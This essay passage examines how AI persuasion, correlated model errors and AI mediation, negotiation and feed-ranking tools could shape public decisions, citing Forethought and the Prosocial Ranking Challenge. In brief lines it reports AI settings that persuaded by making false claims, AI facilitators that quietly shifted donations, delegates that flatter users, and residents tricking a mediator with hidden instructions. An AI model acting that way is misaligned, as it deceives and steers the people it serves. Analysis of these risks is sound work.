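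Influence can also harm a group without making any member less accurate, if it makes their votes less independent. Suppose some residents copy the same AI assistant, which is right 55% of the time, just as they were:

| Residents who copy the assistant | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 50 | 55% |

The copiers all vote the same way, so when 20 of them are wrong, the other 81 residents can seldom outvote them. With 50 copiers, the assistant's answer in effect determines the result. A more accurate assistant would help. If 20 residents copied one that was right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 91% of the time.

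Real voters have never been fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but voters still share evidence, concepts and sources, and a misleading source misleads many of them at once. A popular AI assistant would add another shared source. Switching to a rival might not help much, because different models tend to be wrong about the same things.

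Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. If *k* forecasts have equally variable errors and a correlation of *r* between each pair, averaging them leaves this share of the variance:

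(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Averaging the forecasts of three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85% of the error variance of a single forecast, compared with 47% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human correlation may also come from easier or harder questions, so the true gap could be smaller.

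Spiro then tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from both getting closer to the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. There is good evidence that models share errors, but the spread of those errors to human groups is still conjecture.

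Other people's influence can also make a group more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Becker and colleagues in which social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation, and other work in which short discussions helped groups. An assistant that gives people good evidence could do the same.

### Winning with better tools instead of better reasons

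Many public decisions are partly about values, so the jury theorem does not apply neatly to them. They can still go wrong if persuasion influences them more than reasons do. Suppose 52% of residents in the town deciding whether to close a street to cars would support the closure after hearing the best arguments on both sides. If the car park owner's campaign turns a net three residents in 100 against it, support falls to 49% and the closure loses.

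Suppose a town holds 100 such votes. In a fair debate, the option with the better case would win all of them, but ten would be close enough that the stronger campaign could reverse the result. If the stronger campaign backs the worse option half the time, the town gets about five decisions wrong. That number rises if only one side has better persuasion technology.

Experiments support parts of this account. The AI settings that persuaded people most also produced the most false claims, and people rarely noticed, so a campaign with a weak case could still persuade voters. Ad testing also helps rich campaigns more than poor ones. But no study has shown that AI persuasion decided a real vote. The models that beat champion debaters were commercial products given written instructions, which a small campaign could also afford. A small campaign would find it harder to get access to an audience and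 its data, and a platform that took sides would already have both.

### Agreements that need trust

Suppose the council offers a compromise in which it closes the street for six months and reopens it if shops lose business. A shopkeeper expects to gain $5,000 if the council keeps its word and to lose $10,000 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance that it will is *t*, she should accept when:

5,000 × *t* > 10,000 × (1 − *t*)

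This requires *t* to be above two-thirds. At 70% the deal is worth $500 to her, and at 65% it costs her $250. A small loss of trust can therefore prevent an agreement that would have benefited both sides.

Persuasion technology plausibly lowers trust, since people have less reason to take their opponents at their word if they suspect that AI wrote those opponents' arguments or shaped their views. The evidence for this is thin. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that changing what feeds showed raised people's general trust in others by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that feeds can affect trust a little, but it doesn't show that the existing feeds had lowered trust or that the increase made any agreement easier. The study also measured trust in people generally, while the shopkeeper needs to trust this particular council, and her suspicion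 protects her if the council is manipulating her.

### The case that order matters

Rules for persuasion are themselves collective decisions. If strong persuasion comes first, voters and legislators have to agree on those rules while companies and campaigns are already using it on them. TikTok gave a crude example of a platform using its audience to influence a law about itself when it prompted users to phone Congress. Lawmaking is also slow, so a lead of two or three years can last through a whole round of legislation.

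Early differences in the quality of people's reasoning tools may also grow. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle advanced AI, argues in *AI for epistemics* that people with good tools for reasoning are better at recognising which new tools deserve their trust. People with bad tools find this harder, especially if someone is trying to mislead them. Forethought's examples include the Scientific Revolution as a good case and cults that cut members off from sceptical relatives as a bad one. It accepts that other forces counteract both processes, so neither continues forever.

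*What's important in AI for epistemics* adds a reason to start before anyone knows who will benefit. People are more willing to invest in a new method for finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs. Two parties might agree to fund an automated fact-checker, each confident that the other makes more false claims. Once the results show which party makes more, that party has a reason to oppose the fact-checker.

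The gap may not close without help. One reader of Forethought's article observed that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in mathematics, coding and manipulating people, and much more slowly in fields such as philosophy and long-term strategy. Helping people reach lasting agreements belongs in the slower group, because it takes years to see whether an agreement holds.

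### The case that order matters little

Both capabilities could mature within a few years of each other, because both draw on the same general models. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. The difficulty would then be getting people to trust the right ones. Being months ahead would matter less than a reputation built over years, though Forethought also thinks early products could keep an advantage because people already use them.

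Institutions have made rules about persuasion even while exposed to it. The EU passed the Digital Services Act and the AI Act long after ranked feeds had become part of daily life, and the House passed its bill despite the calls from TikTok users. Citizens have also made laws about advertising and campaign spending that they were themselves exposed to.

The opposite order would not clearly be safer either. In the charity experiments, AI facilitators moved money away from one cause while participants thought the facilitators were helping them discuss. A mediator that everyone trusts could lead them all into the same error, like the assistant in the table, and people may be less alert to it than to an ad.

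The order probably matters most for decisions that people must make soon and cannot easily reverse. A temporary lead for persuasion does limited damage when a town decides whether to close a street, because the council can reconsider next year.

### Speeding up some technologies before others

Most proposals to change the order are based on differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) defines it as the idea that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that make the world safer.

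Governments could slow down persuasion, or researchers could speed up consensus-building. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, 2025) prefer the second approach. Slowing a profitable technology requires almost everyone to cooperate, because other investors can step in when one withdraws, whereas a single funder or laboratory can speed up a useful one. Speeding up a technology also provokes less opposition. Legal limits on manipulative design are a partial attempt to slow persuasion, and the disputes over them show how much resistance such attempts can meet.

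The main argument for expecting results comes from Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). When AI is improving fast, its capabilities can change a lot in a few months, so even a small speed-up could bring a protective tool into use before the danger it addresses. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) adds that early changes affect who has power and which tools are available when later changes arrive. If AI first improves how people find information and coordinate, they can use those improvements to handle more dangerous AI, but they will be in a worse position if misleading systems become embedded in those activities first.

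Forethought suggests several ways to speed up a tool:

- Funders can pay for specialised data and for tests that measure how well a tool works.
- Developers can build better software around existing models or give them further training.
- AI companies and governments can reserve computing power for the tool.
- Designers can make it easy to use, so that institutions adopt it as soon as the technology is ready.

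Data looks like a good starting point for mediation, since a small specialised dataset was enough for the Habermas Machine to beat a larger general model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also expect good datasets to stay useful longer than software written around one model.

They acknowledge that such work may achieve nothing. The market might have built the tool anyway, a subsidy might simply replace private investment, or a new model might do the same job without special training. They reply that a temporary gain can still matter if it comes at a critical time, and that funders can choose tools the market neglects. This argument is reasonable but hypothetical, since there is no measured case of a funder reversing the order of two AI capabilities in this way.

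The technologies are also hard to separate. A reward model that predicts which compromise each resident would accept has learned a lot about what appeals to them. The car park owner could use the same predictions to choose his arguments.

### Forethought's design sketches

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools it would like people to build, including some that would defend people against bad persuasion. One would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading, and another would show how reliable a speaker's past statements on a subject had been. It also proposes recommender systems that optimize for what users endorse in the long run instead of what holds their attention now.

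Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools for reaching agreements. One of them, "fast facilitation", extends the Habermas Machine's approach to groups of 3 to 300. In the street dispute, an AI would interview each resident privately, map where they agree and disagree, look up missing facts, and identify who is most likely to know something that would change the group's understanding. It would then propose a next step, collect objections and try again. Forethought thinks current models can nearly do this, although residents might lie to the system or try to trick it with hidden instructions.

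Automated negotiation is harder. Each side would have its own AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator would hear both sides' private information and search for a deal. The shopkeeper might tell the mediator that she needs $8,000 in compensation when she would accept $2,000. Forethought notes mathematical impossibility results showing that no system can remove every incentive to misrepresent in this way without giving up some good deals. Delegates may also flatter their users instead of serving their interests, and current systems are not secure enough for high-stakes secrets.

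The tools that verify agreements carry the greatest risk of misuse. An AI auditor could read one company's confidential records, tell a second company whether the first had kept a promise, and then delete the data. This could allow the two shoe companies competing through advertising to agree to cut their budgets and confirm that both had done so. The same auditor could also help enforce a secret agreement to raise prices, which would harm everyone who buys shoes.

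Forethought acknowledges this danger and also mentions criminal gangs and coup plots. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) groups the ways people fight collusion into five categories, including fines, audits and leniency for those who confess. Several depend on a trail of evidence or on an insider who might report the scheme. A confidential AI that replaces the employees and deletes the records would remove both.

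Forethought recommends choosing carefully which coordination tools to build. A cartel would gain a lot from confidential deals but little from facilitation that everyone can inspect. Forethought also expects companies to build coordination tools anyway, with less thought for the risks, and considers it an open question which versions are safe. That seems a good reason to start with open mediation of public disputes, where secrecy is less valuable.

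### Public money, purchases and prizes

Businesses will pay for AI tools that speed up negotiation, but Forethought expects societies and diplomats to adopt them more slowly. Left to the market, the tools might mostly help wealthy users, so a company with ten AI negotiators could face residents who have none. Public funding could correct some of this imbalance.

A government could fund research directly, as Britain's ARIA does. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an ARIA interview, Samuele Marro describes work on whether AI agents that don't trust each other can negotiate contracts and keep to them. A purchase commitment would go further by creating a customer. If a government promised to buy 1,000 mediations at $10,000 each from any supplier that met an agreed standard, suppliers would compete for $10 million. But the government would have to define the standard, and a council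 that pays for a mediator may have a stake in what the mediator recommends.

The residents could also buy the mediator through a dominant assurance contract, which Forethought mentions in connection with networking tools. Suppose the organiser needs $10 from each of 1,000 residents and promises $2 to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. The settlement is worth $50 to each resident, so one whose pledge completes the total gains $40. If somebody else refuses, she gets $2. Pledging is better for her in both cases, so she has no reason to wait for others. But a single resident can block the purchase by refusing, which would leave the organiser owing up to $1,998.

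Prizes let funders pay for results without choosing the winner in advance. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) offered $60,000 to researchers who designed better ranking algorithms for social media. Testing each winner would cost about another $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants, so testing five would cost roughly four times as much as the prizes. A prize for mediation would have the same problem, and a cheaper test that measured only approval would reward vague statements. Prizes can also reward better tests instead of better tools, and Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might be more valuable than collecting data directly where a lack of good data is the main obstacle.

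### Changing what feeds show

The challenge led to the largest field test of these ideas so far. Stray and colleagues studied 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. It compared the platforms' usual ranking with five alternatives, three of them from the competition:

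| Alternative | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes about the parties |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones an AI expected both Democrats and Republicans to value |
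| Add News | Added articles from 95 credible and politically varied outlets |

On average, the five changes reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* had found a comparable effect on X, about 2.1 points, after a much shorter period.

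Only two of the five had significant effects on their own: Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and the version that also moved down toxic posts (0.042). Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the bridging used in Community Notes, did not have a significant effect. Its "approval" was predicted by an AI, not measured from real people's ratings. The result is therefore better evidence for showing people more constructive posts and news than for bridging itself.

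The cost in engagement was small and varied by platform:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

X could apparently have reduced hostility while increasing the time people spent on it, which suggests that its ranking was not the best available even for engagement. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X. The study did not measure ad revenue, and it could change feeds only on computers, while most people use social media on phones. A platform would need its own tests to know how much ad revenue a different ranking would cost it.

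Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The alternatives may have replaced posts that people valued, and news is often unpleasant. The version that moved toxic posts down reduced hostility without significantly worsening users' experiences, which makes it the most attractive of the five.

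Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write less hostile posts. This explanation is plausible but untested. They found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The gain in trust appears to have been a secondary outcome, so it could be a chance result among many comparisons.

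A stronger objection is that someone has to decide which posts are good for society, and an algorithm that makes people feel warmer towards their opponents is also influencing them. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Even so, people who think their opponents are dangerous may not want a platform to soften that opinion without telling them. Letting users choose the ranking would address much of this objection, but the most hostile users might be the least likely to choose one that reduces hostility.
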